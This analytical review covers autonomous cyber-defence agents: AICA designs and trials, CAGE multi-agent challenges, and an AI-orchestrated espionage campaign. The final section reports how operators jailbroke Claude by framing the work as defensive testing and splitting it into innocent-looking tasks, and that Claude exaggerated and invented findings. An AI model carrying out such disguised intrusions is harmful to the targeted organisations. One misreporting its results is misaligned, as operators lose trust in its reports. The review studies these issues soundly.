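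In combat, the agent might give crew safety a weight of 0.5, the mission 0.4 and removing the intruder 0.1. Restoring the file then scores 0.72 and shutting down scores 0.24. On a parked vehicle, the weights might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so restoring the file scores 0.55 and shutting down scores 0.83. The person who sets the weights therefore makes much of the decision in advance. But the agent must still recognise whether the vehicle is in combat, and it may rely on a battle management system that the enemy has altered.

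In another version of the example, the vehicle is still parked with its unit when the hostile program starts to spread. Agents on board alert a command node, isolate the affected systems and start automatic recovery. The maintenance team then investigates and finds the program, and agents examine the system logs to work out what happened and how the program probably got in. People and agents can share the investigation when the link works and there is enough time.

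### Lone agents, swarms and cohorts

The AICA report describes three ways to build the defence. The first is a single agent that can do the whole job on its own computer and contact others when circumstances allow. The second is a swarm or cohort of such agents. In the third, each agent performs only one function, such as sensing or planning, and the group does the work of one AICA.

If the functions are split among specialised agents and the enemy disables the only one that plans, the others can still detect an attack but cannot choose a response. The specialists must also exchange messages constantly, which may reveal them to the enemy. A group of complete agents avoids the first problem, because each one can sense, plan and act by itself. In DigitalAnts, by contrast, the roaming Sensors depended on Sentinels to interpret what they found.

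A group of agents also needs a way to coordinate. In the centralised approach, which resembles a cohort, a master agent evaluates the data and commands client agents. The clients can be very simple programs, which suits small devices, or full copies of the master that can take over if it fails.

In the distributed version, which resembles a swarm, agents negotiate tasks among themselves, and any that lose contact can keep protecting their own part of the vehicle. But they need more complicated communications and must agree on what is happening and what to do. During a fast attack, negotiating could cancel out some of the speed that is supposed to justify using software.

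The way the agents are organised does not have to match the command structure of the vehicle or unit. Kott and colleagues point out that a decentralised group of agents can work inside a vehicle that remains under centralised command.

Theron and colleagues are enthusiastic about agents working in groups. They argue that only collective intelligence has a chance of spotting the early signs of a sophisticated attack, because the signs may be spread over many systems. They also welcome emergent behaviour because it could confuse enemy software. Such behaviour results from cooperation between agents and is hard to predict from their individual rules. It could also confuse a friendly commander, a danger Tyugu described as unwanted coalitions.

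The later AICA report is more cautious about cooperation. It requires each agent to be able to work alone, and the designers expect, as Kott and Stump do, that agents will often have to. If Theron and colleagues are right that some attacks are visible only to a group, agents working alone will miss them.

The designers leave the choice among the three options open, saying it should depend on the system, its computing power, its communications and the cost. They have not finished the rules for negotiation or the methods for admitting new members and dealing with members that change sides. To establish trust, they suggest secret keys shared in advance and hardware that can prove which software a device is running. Existing hardware of this kind checks the software only when a device starts up, so it could miss an agent that the enemy takes over later.

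### Limits, mistakes and the commander's role

Like the agent that Kott and Stump described, AICA may take destructive action only under rules of engagement and only on the computer where it resides. It may copy itself to another friendly computer only in exceptional cases of military necessity that people have specified beforehand. Kott and colleagues use this limit on copying to answer an old objection to "good viruses", helpful programs that spread by themselves. They argue that AICA would spread only under explicit conditions and only between authorised military machines.

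Other parts of the AICA report do not fit these limits. In the Blue-17 story, the agent destroys the software of an agent on another device, which the first limit forbids. The chapter on action says that an agent's active defence might include attack "under some circumstances" but does not describe them. A commander would need a consistent set of rules before putting such an agent on a vehicle.

Even an agent that obeys its limits can do harm. Like Kott and Stump, the designers would weigh that harm against what the enemy might do if the agent did not act. They also want the agent itself to assess the risks and benefits of each destructive action.

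This comparison requires error rates, which the designers do not provide. Suppose an agent examines 100,000 programs, of which 100 are hostile. If it recognises 99% of the hostile programs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 hostile programs and 999 harmless ones. If it deletes everything it flags, about ten of every eleven deletions will remove harmless software. Isolating a program first, as Blue-17 did, makes such mistakes easier to undo, although isolation can still interrupt a service at a bad moment.

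For weapons, Thomas and Drašar suggest that a person should have the final say in decisions with lethal consequences, or that engineers should physically separate the weapons from any system the agent can reach. Separation is simple and strong, but it conflicts with another requirement in the AICA report, that the agent observe and influence every computer under its protection, including those that control physical equipment. Separation would prevent the agent from defending the weapon's computer.

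Before a mission, people choose the agent's goals, write its rules of engagement and load its initial knowledge. While a link exists, a controller can direct the agent, as in Kott and Stump's design. The controller can also update the agent's software and request data to judge whether it is still trustworthy. The controller may be a person or an automated command node, so a working link does not guarantee human control. Kott expects direct human control of intelligent agents to become impossible, or to be limited to decisions about particular destructive actions.

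When the link fails, the agent has only its earlier instructions. If it asks a question and receives no reply, it decides locally, in effect treating the lack of a reply as permission. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott describe a semi-autonomous alternative in which the agent waits for an analyst whenever its confidence is low or moderate. That would prevent some mistakes, but an enemy could then paralyse the agent by jamming its radio. A compromise would be to list in advance which actions the agent may take without a reply, for example allowing it to isolate a program but not to delete one. The AICA report contains no such list, and it treats how and why to overrule an agent's goals as a research question.

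### The first prototypes

The designers outlined a three-phase development programme lasting eight or nine years. The first phase would produce an agent that could plan and carry out repairs, and would compare its plans with those of experienced human defenders. The second would add learning and conflicting goals. The third would cover cooperation between agents, interaction with people and trustworthiness. This order postpones the hardest questions about command until the agent can act. Théron and Kott did not expect the technology to be ready for daily military use for 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 to 2034.

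Some partial prototypes already existed. One of them, AHEAD, had working decoy tools, but its developers were still building the controller that would decide how to use them.

A separate body, the AICA International Working Group, spent 2021 building AICAproto21, the first prototype based on the reference architecture. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a self-contained demonstration that could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action. The team assembled it from open-source programs in containers, packages that let software run the same way on different computers. This made the prototype quick to build and easy to extend.

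The team concentrated on the framework and tried only a limited range of scenarios. They left automated reasoning for later, so AICAproto21 did not test the kind of planning that sets AICA apart from an automated defence. Running several containers at once may also be too much for the small computers in drones and weapons. Blakely and colleagues ask whether a single program written from scratch would save enough computing power to justify the extra work.

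### The Cyber Coalition trial

The next AICA test was a small experiment within Cyber Coalition 2022, NATO's largest annual cyber-defence exercise. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Cyber Coalition 2022 Concludes in Estonia* (2022) reports that more than 1,000 defenders from 26 member countries, along with partners, took part in Tallinn and remotely between 28 November and 2 December.

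*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) compared six teams. Each had a network that depended on a simulated power micro-grid, a small local electricity system. The teams had to monitor the grid, complete a list of objectives and stop the other teams from completing theirs. The researchers gave an AICA prototype to three teams chosen at random. They measured how long each team's systems stayed running and asked the teams about their experience.

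The setting was an imaginary military base. According to SoS-VO's *NATO Tests AI’s Ability to Protect Critical Infrastructure Against Cyberattacks*, a summary on a website for security researchers, critical systems could go offline if the power failed for more than ten minutes. SoS-VO's *International Experts Put Argonne's Cybersecurity Defense Software Through the Wringer* describes the prototype as software that collects data, learns about its surroundings and advises users what to do next. Blakely and colleagues list its automated responses among the things to improve, so it apparently also took some actions itself.

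The main finding in the abstract is that the prototype needed better automated responses and ways of interacting with its operators. The abstract includes no claim that the three teams with the agent kept their systems running longer, and no operating times for either group. The trial is therefore evidence that people from several countries could use a prototype in a realistic exercise, but not that the prototype helped them.

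Six teams are too few to show a modest benefit. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so even if the agent had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three teams with it would take the top three places. Any weaker result could easily be due to differences in skill. The teams were also trying to obstruct one another, so one team's success could cause another's failure. Because each team knew whether it had the agent, its expectations may have influenced its report.

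The prototype's developers also had a large part in evaluating it. The US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory developed the prototype with help from Amazon Web Services, and Argonne researcher Nathaniel Evans led the AICA working group. Benjamin Blakely, also of Argonne, led the trial and was first author of both the prototype description and the evaluation. Random assignment and the measurement of operating time offer some protection against bias, but an independent test would be more convincing.

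The trial also differed greatly from the situation in Kott's argument. Cyber defenders, the specialists Kott expects to be missing, were present to receive the agent's advice. A ten-minute power limit leaves time for a person to read an alert and respond, so meeting it would not prove that decisions must be made at machine speed. The abstract doesn't mention a deliberate loss of contact with headquarters or cooperation among agents in a swarm or cohort.

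More recent work has also studied AI as an aid to human commanders. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares an AI agent's defence plans with those of 17 human teams given the same scenario and orders in NATO's 2025 Locked Shields exercise, concentrating on which systems to protect first and how to divide resources. The researchers conclude that AI can greatly speed up a leader's planning but that people and machines still need to work together in a complex operation. This kind of agent saves time before the fighting starts and leaves the decision with a person, whereas AICA is supposed to decide when no person can. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train teams of agents in simulated networks, which let the researchers repeat an attack thousands of times and compare ways of dividing the work.

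## Experiments with teams of agents in simulated military networks

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share defence research, has run four public competitions for software that defends a simulated network, called the CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenges. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, the first ran from August 2021 to February 2022 and the second from April to July 2022. Each had a single defending agent. In Challenge 3, which ended in February 2023, a team of agents had to protect a group of drones, and in Challenge 4, in 2024, a team had to protect a military base.

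All four experiments use a simulator named CybORG. The organisers supply the network, its ordinary users and the attackers, and competitors supply the defenders. People set the goals and scoring rules beforehand and then take no part, so nobody approves actions or can call them off.

### Learning from a score

The organisers intended the challenges mainly for reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards and penalties. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. It practises in episodes of a fixed number of steps.

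Working out which moves earned the score is difficult. If an intruder enters at step 40 and shuts down a server at step 90, the penalty arrives 50 steps after the mistake. Teams make this harder because when five agents share one score, an agent that acted well can receive a penalty for another's error. All five also change as they learn, so a habit that worked well with an agent's partners early in training may not work later.

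### Challenge 3: a swarm of drones

In Challenge 3, 18 drones relay messages for people on the ground. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes the setting as disaster relief, where nobody on the spot has the skill or time to repair a drone's software. Every drone leaves the factory with hidden malware that activates at random. The malware then deletes the defending agent on that drone and takes full control, so only an agent on another drone can retake the drone.

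Each agent observes whether its last action worked, which drones it has blocked and whether it has detected malicious activity. It also observes the positions of drones within radio range, but little else. It cannot steer, because a separate program moves the drones.

An agent has 56 possible actions. It can remove a low-level intruder from its own drone, retake any of the 18 drones, block or allow traffic from any of them, or wait. An intruder that breaks into a neighbouring drone gains full control one step later, so the agent there has a single turn to remove it. The break-in raises an alarm only half the time and removal works 90% of the time, so an agent relying on that alarm alone would save its drone in about 45% of cases.

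An attempt to retake a drone succeeds 75% of the time but uses 10 of the 100 units of bandwidth on every drone along the route. Ten such attempts through one drone in the same step would leave it no bandwidth for the network's normal messages. Other drones also mistake the rescue for an attack 15% of the time.

At each step an agent can broadcast 16 bits to its neighbours, enough for 65,536 different messages. The competitors decide what the messages mean. No agent has authority over another, so the team is a swarm unless a competitor builds in leadership.

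The team loses a point whenever the malware blocks or intercepts a message, or a message fails because there is too little bandwidth or no route. With 18 messages per step and 500 steps, the worst possible score is −9,000. If the malware captures every drone, the team also loses 18 points for each remaining step, so a team that loses its last drone at step 400 loses another 1,800 points. Even a perfect defence would usually score below zero, because some drones drift out of reach.

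Eight teams submitted 12 approaches. The best in the provisional ranking of July 2023 was Canary, a set of rules that Hicks and colleagues wrote by hand. The agents they trained with ordinary reinforcement learning performed poorly. The researchers improved these agents by making sure each observation contained the necessary information, using the hand-written agents to guide training, and choosing the rewards more carefully. Hand-written and learning-based agents working together then beat all earlier results.

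The ranking therefore supports the idea that a swarm can defend itself without a leader, but it is weaker evidence that software can work out how to do so, since people devised the plan that the best entry followed.

### Challenge 4: five defenders for a military base

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* is set in the invented country of Florin, which uses drones to patrol its border. Neighbouring Guilder attacks the base that coordinates the patrols. The organisers included defence laboratories from four of the partner countries. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that they wanted a team of agents because a single agent struggles to cope with a large network.

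Five agents defend the base. Two field networks have two security zones each, with one agent per zone, and the fifth agent guards all three zones of the headquarters. A contractor's network has no defender, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there. Each zone has 4 to 16 computers, and the number changes each episode so that agents cannot memorise one layout.

An agent receives alerts about the computers in its own area, the current phase of the mission, and the rules on which zones may communicate. Alerts can be false, because ordinary users occasionally do things that look suspicious. Some agents can also send each other 8-bit messages. The main defensive actions take different amounts of time:

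| Action | Purpose | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Look for malicious files on a computer | 2 |
| Deploy a decoy | Set up a false service that reveals an intruder | 2 |
| Remove | Stop malicious processes | 3 |
| Restore | Return a computer to a known good state | 5 |
| Block or allow traffic | Close or open a link between zones | 1 |

An agent cannot cancel an action once it has started.

The team starts at zero and loses points when users cannot work, when they use a service the attacker has compromised, and when the attacker disrupts a system. The penalties reflect a commander's priorities, which TTCP sets before the episode and the agents cannot change. For example, when a user cannot do local work in Operational Zone A, the team loses one point in the first phase but ten while that zone's mission is active. An entry's score is its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps, all against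 the same type of scripted attacker.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that the winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. KEEP placed fifth of 14 with −193.68. Its designers state in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) that it was the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. KEEP represents the network as a graph of connected objects, so the same policy can handle zones of different sizes. As in Challenge 3, agents that had learned everything themselves finished behind those with hand-written rules.

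### One policy chooses the task, another carries it out

A flat policy chooses among all available actions at once. For a zone with 16 computers, the four actions that target a computer give 64 choices, and blocking or allowing traffic with eight other zones adds 16 more. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the decision between a coordinating policy, which first chooses the kind of task, and an executing policy trained for that task, which then chooses the action. For recovery tasks, the executing policy has only 32 choices: Remove or Restore on each of the 16 computers.

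The winning team in the first CAGE Challenge already used a hierarchy. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes how the team trained one policy against each of two kinds of attacker, then a third policy that only chose which of the first two to use. The winners report in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the hierarchy did better than either specialist policy alone.

H-MARL, published in October 2024, applied the idea to teams in Challenge 4. It divides the work by task instead of by attacker, with separate executing policies for investigating computers, recovering them and controlling traffic. The coordinating policy follows handwritten rules in H-MARL Expert and learns when to use each executing policy in H-MARL Meta. In both versions the hierarchy is inside each of the five defenders, none of which commands the others, so it is not a cohort in NATO's sense.

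Suppose the mission in Operational Zone A is active and the agent there receives an alert about one computer. The coordinating policy might first choose investigation, because the alert may be false. The investigating policy selects that computer and analyses it, which takes two steps and reveals a malicious file. The coordinating policy then chooses recovery, and the recovery policy must choose between Remove and Restore.

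Remove is quicker, but it fails against an intruder who has gained full control of the computer. Restore works in that case, but the computer is out of use for five steps, and the team loses ten points each time its user tries to work. If the recovery policy wrongly tries Remove first, it wastes three steps before it can start the restoration. The intruder needs only two steps to disrupt the system, so the mistake could easily lose the team ten points. The result therefore depends on the recovery policy's choice of action even when the coordinating policy has chosen the right task.

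Rice and colleagues collected the published scores of the main hierarchical defenders and competing systems. ACDZero (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searches through possible future outcomes before acting. HC-MARL (2026) has two-level and three-level versions.

| Defender | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | Hierarchy with hand-written coordination | −129.53 |
| HC-MARL | Two-level hierarchy | −131.6 |
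| HC-MARL | Three-level hierarchy | −146.2 |
| ACDZero | Search through possible futures | −150.03 |
| H-MARL Meta | Hierarchy with learned coordination | −181.62 |
| KEEP | Single policy on a graph | −193.68 |

The hierarchical systems score well, but it is unclear whether hierarchy is the reason. H-MARL lost 52 points when learned coordination replaced its hand-written rules, which left it only 12 points ahead of KEEP. Adding a third level did not help HC-MARL. HC-MARL also restricts its agents' choices according to signs of compromise, and without this restriction the three-level version falls to −388.5, far below KEEP. Its place in the table is also uncertain because it used seven agents, while the official scenario has five.

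The scoring also has a flaw. CybORG deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the challenge's published tables. When Rice and colleagues ran H-MARL Expert and KEEP on the same 100 episodes, H-MARL was 50.89 points ahead, and 40.3 of those points came from ordering fewer restorations. A real commander would also want to avoid needless restorations, but might not count each one as a one-point loss.

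Small differences in rank mean little. Rice and colleagues ran identical copies of KEEP and found that their average scores could differ by as much as 14.9 points through chance alone, more than the 4.65 points that separated the top two entries in the competition.

### Teams that use language models

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of some or all of the five defenders. A program translated each observation into plain text, and the model returned an action and a reason for it. The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert and did not mention the score or the simulation.

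The researchers also assigned meanings to the bits in the 8-bit messages. The first five bits show which agents' areas suspicious activity has come from, the next two show the level of compromise in the sender's own area, and the last shows whether the sender is busy. For example, 10000111 means that suspicious activity has come from the first agent's area, an intruder has administrator rights in the sender's area, and the sender is busy. The message does not identify the infected computer or include orders.

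Teams trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493 against several kinds of attacker, while teams made up only of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disruption, the language models did worse than no defence. They also misread messages, for instance by attributing one to the wrong agent. Tyugu expected such misunderstandings to be common.

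Castro and colleagues reply that the comparison favours agents trained on the scoring rules. They also call the rules unrealistic, because many real intruders leave services running. An agent could lose points for briefly interrupting a service to expel a spy. Both objections are reasonable, but Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per experiment, and better models have since appeared.

Their figures on speed are more directly relevant to the tempo claim. An experiment took 45 seconds with trained agents and 4,705 seconds with language models. At the language models' pace, the 100 episodes of an official entry would take about 65 hours, and the competition allowed three hours. The delay did not lower the score, because CybORG waits for every agent to choose before it moves to the next step, so a slow defender faces the same attack as a fast one. CAGE scores therefore cannot be used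 to determine whether machine speed is necessary, or how much a pause for human approval would weaken the defence.

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports better results in a different simulator, Cyberwheel. The US Military Academy and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, supported the work. The defender consists of a planner, which chooses a part of the network to protect for five steps, and an executor, which decides at each step whether to set up a decoy, isolate a computer or do nothing. A trained policy or a language model not specially trained for the task could fill either role.

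On a network of 1,010 computers, the attacker disrupted its target in 15.2% of steps when the planner and executor both used trained policies. Disruption fell to 9.25% when Llama-3.3-70B replaced the trained planner, and to zero when it filled both roles. On the smallest network, of 15 computers, giving the model only the planning role made the result much worse, raising disruption from 1.22% to 16.45%.

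Three quite different models produced exactly the same results when used as planners on the largest network. They may have chosen the same areas, or the trained executor may have made little use of their choices. Either way, improving the planner did little good while the executor stayed the same. Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from better execution alone.

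The near-perfect results warrant some caution because they come from 20 episodes for each arrangement, with one random seed and one scripted attacker. The published results list only the attacker's successes and failures, and omit how long the models took to decide and how many healthy computers the defender isolated. The simulator's reward penalises such isolation, but a defender can still stop an intruder from spreading by disconnecting a large part of the network, which a commander might find worse than the intrusion.

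### Orders to a busy agent

Rice and colleagues began by studying what a human supervisor could add to a trained defender. They first used a script as the supervisor. The script had exact information about which computers the attacker had entered and ordered an agent to restore them, waiting at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent.

Many of the supervisor's orders had no effect because CybORG discards a new order, without an error message, if the agent is still carrying out an earlier action. Against a harsher attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote, KEEP's agents executed 60.5% of the orders and H-MARL's only 35.8%. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, both sets of agents executed about 99%. The average score rose by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL, although the supervisor was no better informed than before.

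Part of the damage came from the supervisor waiting 32 steps after each lost order before trying again, as a person might who believed the order had gone through. CybORG also deducted a point for each discarded restoration. Against the ordinary attacker, a supervisor with perfect information lowered both defenders' scores when it ignored whether they were busy.

Rice and colleagues want the simulator to reject such orders openly. Its maintainers reply that it is meant to discard them, and TTCP's rules require agents to wait until an action is complete. The rules do not specify what happens to an order that arrives too early. This fault is in one simulator, and a script with perfect information is a poor model of a tired officer reading doubtful alerts. But any human on the loop also needs to be able to tell whether an agent received an order and acted on it.

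### From the simulator to a real network

The standard attacker in Challenge 4 follows a fixed table of probabilities, whereas in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge rival systems attacked one another. When the attacker fully controls a computer but has not yet explored the surrounding network, it explores half the time and otherwise disrupts or degrades a service. It normally picks its next computer at random. It does not analyze the defenders' behavior or time its most effective action for a critical moment in the mission.

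Rice and colleagues made the attacker more aggressive without giving it any new abilities. It gained control of computers faster, returned more often to those it already held and spent more of its time causing disruption. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, making both losses about six times as large. H-MARL Expert still scored better than KEEP, but the absolute scores are a poor guide to how either would fare against an enemy who chose different tactics.

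Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with a repaired version of its training program, using three different random seeds. The resulting agents scored between −317 and −190. Because the same training method can produce agents with such different scores, an armed force would have to test each agent rather than approve the method once.

CybORG also makes recovery and scoring easier than they would be on a real network. Restoring a computer in the simulator always takes five steps and never fails, while a real backup may be missing, out of date or infected. The simulator tracks which computers the attacker controls, so it can score every episode accurately. On a real network an intrusion may go unnoticed for months, so a defender would have no reliable score to learn from.

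The Defence Science and Technology Group, the Australian laboratory that helps run the challenges, says autonomous cyber operations need further research before they can become an operational capability. It presents Challenge 4 as a way to involve outside AI researchers and prepare for practical demonstrations. Kiely and colleagues add that multi-agent defenders are costly to develop and that researchers have few places to test them against an adversary. Letting an untrained agent practise on a working military network would be irresponsible, so some form of simulation is hard to avoid.

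They also took some steps against overfitting, the tendency of a learned policy to work only under the conditions it was trained in. The size of each zone varies, and Kiely and colleagues tested the best agents from the top four teams against stealthier and more aggressive attackers. These measures make the challenge a fairer comparison of designs, but the attackers still follow scripts. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in regular use on a real network that chooses its responses through reinforcement learning. The automated responses that organisations use follow playbooks, which people write in advance.

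## A state-sponsored espionage campaign run by coordinated AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the language model Claude, detected a group using teams of Claude agents against real organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned the accounts it found, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report published that November, and from interviews with the company's staff.

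### Thirty targets and a handful of intrusions

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four, a success rate of about 13%. Some early coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise a careful account, opens by saying that Anthropic claimed the hackers breached at least 30 organisations.

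The agents collected account details, system settings and company secrets, then sorted them by intelligence value. Anthropic reports no sabotage, but it found signs that the operators later handed their access to other teams for longer operations.

Nobody has publicly identified a military unit behind the campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. He also said the operators' behaviour and infrastructure resembled those of earlier Chinese groups. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. This schedule can suggest the operators' country, but it can't show who employed them. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

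China's embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had yet confirmed it, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor", but it closely follows Anthropic's account and so adds little independent support.

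### People, a framework and executing agents

GTG-1002 divided the work between people, a software framework and Claude agents, which made it a cohort in NATO's terms. The people built the framework and entered a target. The framework broke the operation into small tasks, assigned them to the agents, recorded their progress and combined the results. The agents examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted data.

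Anthropic is not entirely clear about what coordinated the operation. In one passage Claude breaks the operation into tasks, while in another it is the "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that tracks the attack and decides when to move to the next phase. The coordination was probably done by a mixture of conventional programs and Claude. A commander would want to know how much of it Claude did, because a language model may interpret its goal in ways its operators did not expect.

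The operators also hid the purpose of the work from the agents. They presented it as defensive security testing and divided it into tasks that looked legitimate individually. Unlike the command nodes that Salmond and colleagues proposed, GTG-1002's agents did not know the intended result, so they couldn't judge whether a task still served it. That judgement had to come from the framework or from people. The deception also shows that training an agent to refuse harmful orders is much less useful if the agent cannot see what an order is part of.

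Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Once it was finished, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Most of the agents' tools were existing open-source security programs, and the group's own development went mainly into connecting them to Claude.

### The points at which people decided

People kept four kinds of decision:

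- which organisations to target;
- whether to move from examining a target to breaking in;
- whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network;
- which data to take and keep.

In the shorter announcement of its full report, Anthropic estimates that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. If the attacks on all 30 targets had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 decisions. The actual number was presumably lower, because most of the intrusions failed.

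A human was in the loop at these points. Klein told CyberScoop that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not begin testing them until a person reviewed the list. Between approvals, the agents chose and carried out their own actions.

Anthropic gives two examples of how long each side worked:

| Job | Agents' work | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness and enter the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
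| Extract and sort the contents of a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Based on the longest times in each row, the person accounts for 4% of the time spent on the first job and 5% on the second. Yet Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign and people did the other 10 to 20%. It based this estimate on the pace, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not explain whether the figure is a share of time, of actions or of something else. Anthropic could also see only how the group used Claude, so it would probably have missed any time operators spent checking files on their own computers.

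The reviews may have been shallow. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 500 words in two minutes, so the shortest reviews could cover little more than the agent's own summary. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports Klein's examples of what operators told Claude at the checkpoints, including "Yes, continue" and "Don't continue". CyberScoop, by contrast, describes "constant human validation and review" and counts at least four steps at which a person checked the output or sent Claude back to work. Both descriptions could be accurate if the checks were frequent but usually brief.

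It is also unclear how much the approvals controlled. In the database example, the agent downloads the complete results and gives itself a lasting way back into the system before anyone approves the "final exfiltration targets". If the download had already taken the data out of the victim's network, the operator was only choosing which stolen data to keep. In one passage, people authorise the use of stolen passwords to move through a network, but another mentions approval only for particularly sensitive systems. Under the second arrangement, an agent could enter dozens of ordinary computers without approval. A military commander who had to answer for the operation would need to know which arrangement was in force.

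### What the pace of requests shows

At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally announced the rate as thousands of requests per second and corrected it the next day. At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take almost 17 minutes instead of one second.

This pace rules out a person typing every command. Anthropic also takes it as proof that Claude was working autonomously and not merely advising someone, but a simple script can make several requests a second, so speed alone is poor evidence that software was choosing its actions. Anthropic also observed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote back. This is better evidence, because it suggests that Claude was analysing stolen material itself instead of explaining it to a reader.

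Waiting for approval slowed the attackers little during working hours, since a ten-minute review adds about 4% to a four-hour job. Outside working hours the delay could be much longer. A result ready at seven on a Friday evening might wait 62 hours for somebody to read it on Monday morning. The operators evidently accepted such delays, which usually matter little to spies who hope to stay in a network for months.

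The agents gave the group more capacity. Klein thought the same work would have needed a team of about ten people, and the framework could examine several targets in parallel while keeping a separate record for each. This supports the workload version of the tempo claim, but it does not show that people were too slow to make the main decisions, since they still made them.

### Invented findings and the cost of checking

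Claude frequently exaggerated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to check every claimed result carefully, and it considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That is hard to reconcile with the review times. If an agent extracted a database and reported 200 findings that each took three minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours, longer than the agent needed for the whole job. A 20-minute review would cover only six. Either the operators did most of their checking at other times or they took many results on trust. Anthropic publishes neither an error rate nor the hours spent on checking, so the agents may have saved less human labour than the 80 to 90% figure suggests.

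Some errors are easier to catch than others. A false password fails as soon as an agent tries it, although the failed attempt may alert the defenders. A claim that a document contains a trade secret is harder for software to test, and the operators might need someone who knows the industry to check it.

A cohort can also spread an error. If one executing agent wrongly reports that it has access to a server, the coordinating layer may assign five more agents to work that depends on it. Claude also wrote the records that operators used to take over from one another, so an invented finding could persist from one shift to the next. In espionage, such an error wastes time or produces a misleading intelligence report. In an attack meant to support troops, a false report that agents had disabled an enemy radar could get people killed.

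### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Many security researchers objected that they could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to look for the same intruder. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects similar criticism. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn noted that Anthropic did not identify the tools or the information taken, and that little in the report was verifiable.

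Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This may help those organisations defend themselves, but it does not let outsiders test the company's claims. The Stack points out that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier in a report on another group, believed to be linked to China, that it thought was using language models.

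Beaumont also argued that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the tools but says their coordination was new. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), members of its threat team, later went further in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, questioning whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk a group poses. The campaign could therefore still have been dangerous even if, as Beaumont argued, its techniques were familiar. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that the agents offered speed and scale but wondered whether this was enough to make hackers prefer language models, despite their limitations, to other kinds of automation.

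In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group doubts that attackers can get results from these models that nobody else can, and asks why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the work that Claude did, not the rate at which it complied or succeeded. Anthropic also reported frequent errors and said that most of the intrusions failed.

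Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released open models. Anthropic stands to gain from the report, in which it recommends AI for cyber defence and describes Claude as crucial to it. But the company also admitted that customers had used its product to break into several organisations before it stopped them.

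Saade found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude, a closely monitored American model, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be caught in order to send Washington a message. She offered no direct evidence for this, and the group may have considered Claude the best tool available.

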